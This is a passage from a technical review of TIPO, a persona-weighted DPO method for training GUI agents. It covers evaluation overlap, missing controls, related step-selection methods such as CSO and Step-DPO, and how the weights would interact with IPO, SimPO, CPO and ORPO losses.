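TIPO's training signal may also overlap with the evaluation. The adherence scores rely partly on predefined rules to count protective and convenient actions. If those rules resemble the ones used to set TIPO's weights, TIPO trains most heavily on the actions that the evaluation counts. That would be useful if the rules describe what users want, but it would make the comparison with the other objectives less fair.

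The weights also change the overall strength of training. β scales the gradient and thus the effective learning speed, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out. If most weights are below 1, TIPO resembles DPO with a lower average β, which might help on its own. Lin and colleagues do not report a search over β or a run with random weights.

He and colleagues included both controls in their chat experiments. They had language models rate the size and certainty of the quality gap in each pair, and turned the ratings into β values between 0.03 and 0.3. On AlpacaEval 2, their default version scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than random β values from the same range on the three models where they tested both. But it scored 0.1 to 0.6 points lower than ordinary DPO with the best of three fixed β values. The ratings evidently contained useful information,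 but tuning a single β worked about as well.

One informative control for TIPO would shuffle the weights among the positions of each trajectory, which keeps their average but removes the persona information. Another would apply the unshuffled weights to SFT. If weighted SFT performed nearly as well as TIPO, the labels would matter more than the preference loss.

With preference pairs, developers don't have to write checks for each task and persona, but labeling steps with a rule-based score brings back some of that work. Lin and colleagues suggest using TIPO for other preferences, such as cost, risk tolerance or accessibility. Each would need its own rules for which steps express it.

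### Other ways to emphasise steps

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for emphasising a few steps in agent training. Its method, CSO, looks for decisions that turn a failed task into a successful one. At each step of a failed trajectory, a stronger model proposes five alternatives. If a scoring model rates the original action poorly and an alternative highly, the agent takes the alternative and continues by itself. The two actions become a DPO pair only if the agent then finishes the task.

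CSO trained on only 16% of the steps, in effect giving those a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 49.5% on 103 research questions from the GAIA benchmark, a 37% relative improvement over SFT. CSO beat the other training methods by at least 5 points, including ETO and a version of DPO that used the same scoring model at every step. That margin is only about five questions, although the researchers averaged three runs. CSO also checks the outcomes, which improves the labels, so the gain doesn't come from selecting steps alone.

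CSO's criterion wouldn't work for personas, because both browser trajectories succeed and no choice between them would count as critical. The methods for mathematics have the same problem. *Step-DPO* trains on the first incorrect step of a solution, and *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses step-wise rewards from a model that rates the reasoning. Persona alignment needs another way to measure the importance of each step, and TIPO uses the rule-based score.

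Other methods use a different unit or put the weight elsewhere in the loss. *SDPO* (2025) selects segments of social dialogues instead of single turns, which might suit protective behaviour that takes several taps. *AgentHER* (2026) gives each relabelled agent trajectory one weight between 0.3 and 1 and puts it outside the sigmoid, so it scales the gradient without changing how quickly the gradient fades. Like TIPO's weight, Chen and Yuille's length-scaled coefficient is a separate β for each action, but it doesn't depend on the persona.

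*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) matches each step of the chosen trajectory with the most similar step of the rejected one, keeping the order. Each action is then evaluated in its own context, and trajectories of different lengths need no placeholders. The basic loss weights all matched steps equally, so persona weights could be added. But if the chosen trajectory has four steps and the rejected one has six, at least two rejected steps remain unmatched. Like TIPO's gate, this can leave the agent without a direct signal to omit a protective step.

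### Using the weights with other objectives

Step weights could also be used with objectives other than DPO. *GPO* (2025) combined critical-step selection with five optimisation algorithms on reasoning tasks. Adding this selection to DPO raised all seven reported scores by 1 to 7 points. This suggests that emphasis on certain steps can transfer between objectives, but it is not evidence that persona weights would.

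If IPO's margin m were multiplied by the step's weight w, training would eventually give neutral steps larger margins than persona steps. The loss would become (w m − 1/(2τ))², whose target is m = 1/(2τw). With τ = 0.1, the target would be 5 for a persona step with a weight of 1 and 20 for a neutral step with a weight of 0.25. Putting the weight outside the square keeps both targets at 5. Multiplying the target by the weight instead would give 5 and 1.25, which is closer to what TIPO is meant to do.

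SimPO has a similar problem. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows that β affects both the size of SimPO's gradient and how the gradient varies with the gap between the outputs. If the weight multiplied only β, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the target gap would be 0.5 per token for the persona step and 2 for the neutral step. Multiplying both β and γ by the weight would keep the target at 0.5 for both steps.

For CPO and ORPO, the likelihood term would also have to skip the no_action steps. Otherwise it would train the agent to write them, even if the preference loss had a gate. The likelihood term could also use the persona weights. This might help more than weighting the preference loss, because most of the likelihood term's signal normally comes from format and wording.

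No published work appears to have tested these combinations, or TIPO on another dataset, and newer benchmarks don't fill the gap yet. Ning and colleagues left several open-weight agents built for operating screens out of their main comparison, although these are closer to Lin and colleagues' planner than the large general models they included. Some of the agents couldn't fit the user's full activity history into their context, and MAI-UI-8B wrote so many malformed actions that it scored only 16.9% on carrying out the required operations. Such failures would have hidden any difference in personalisation.
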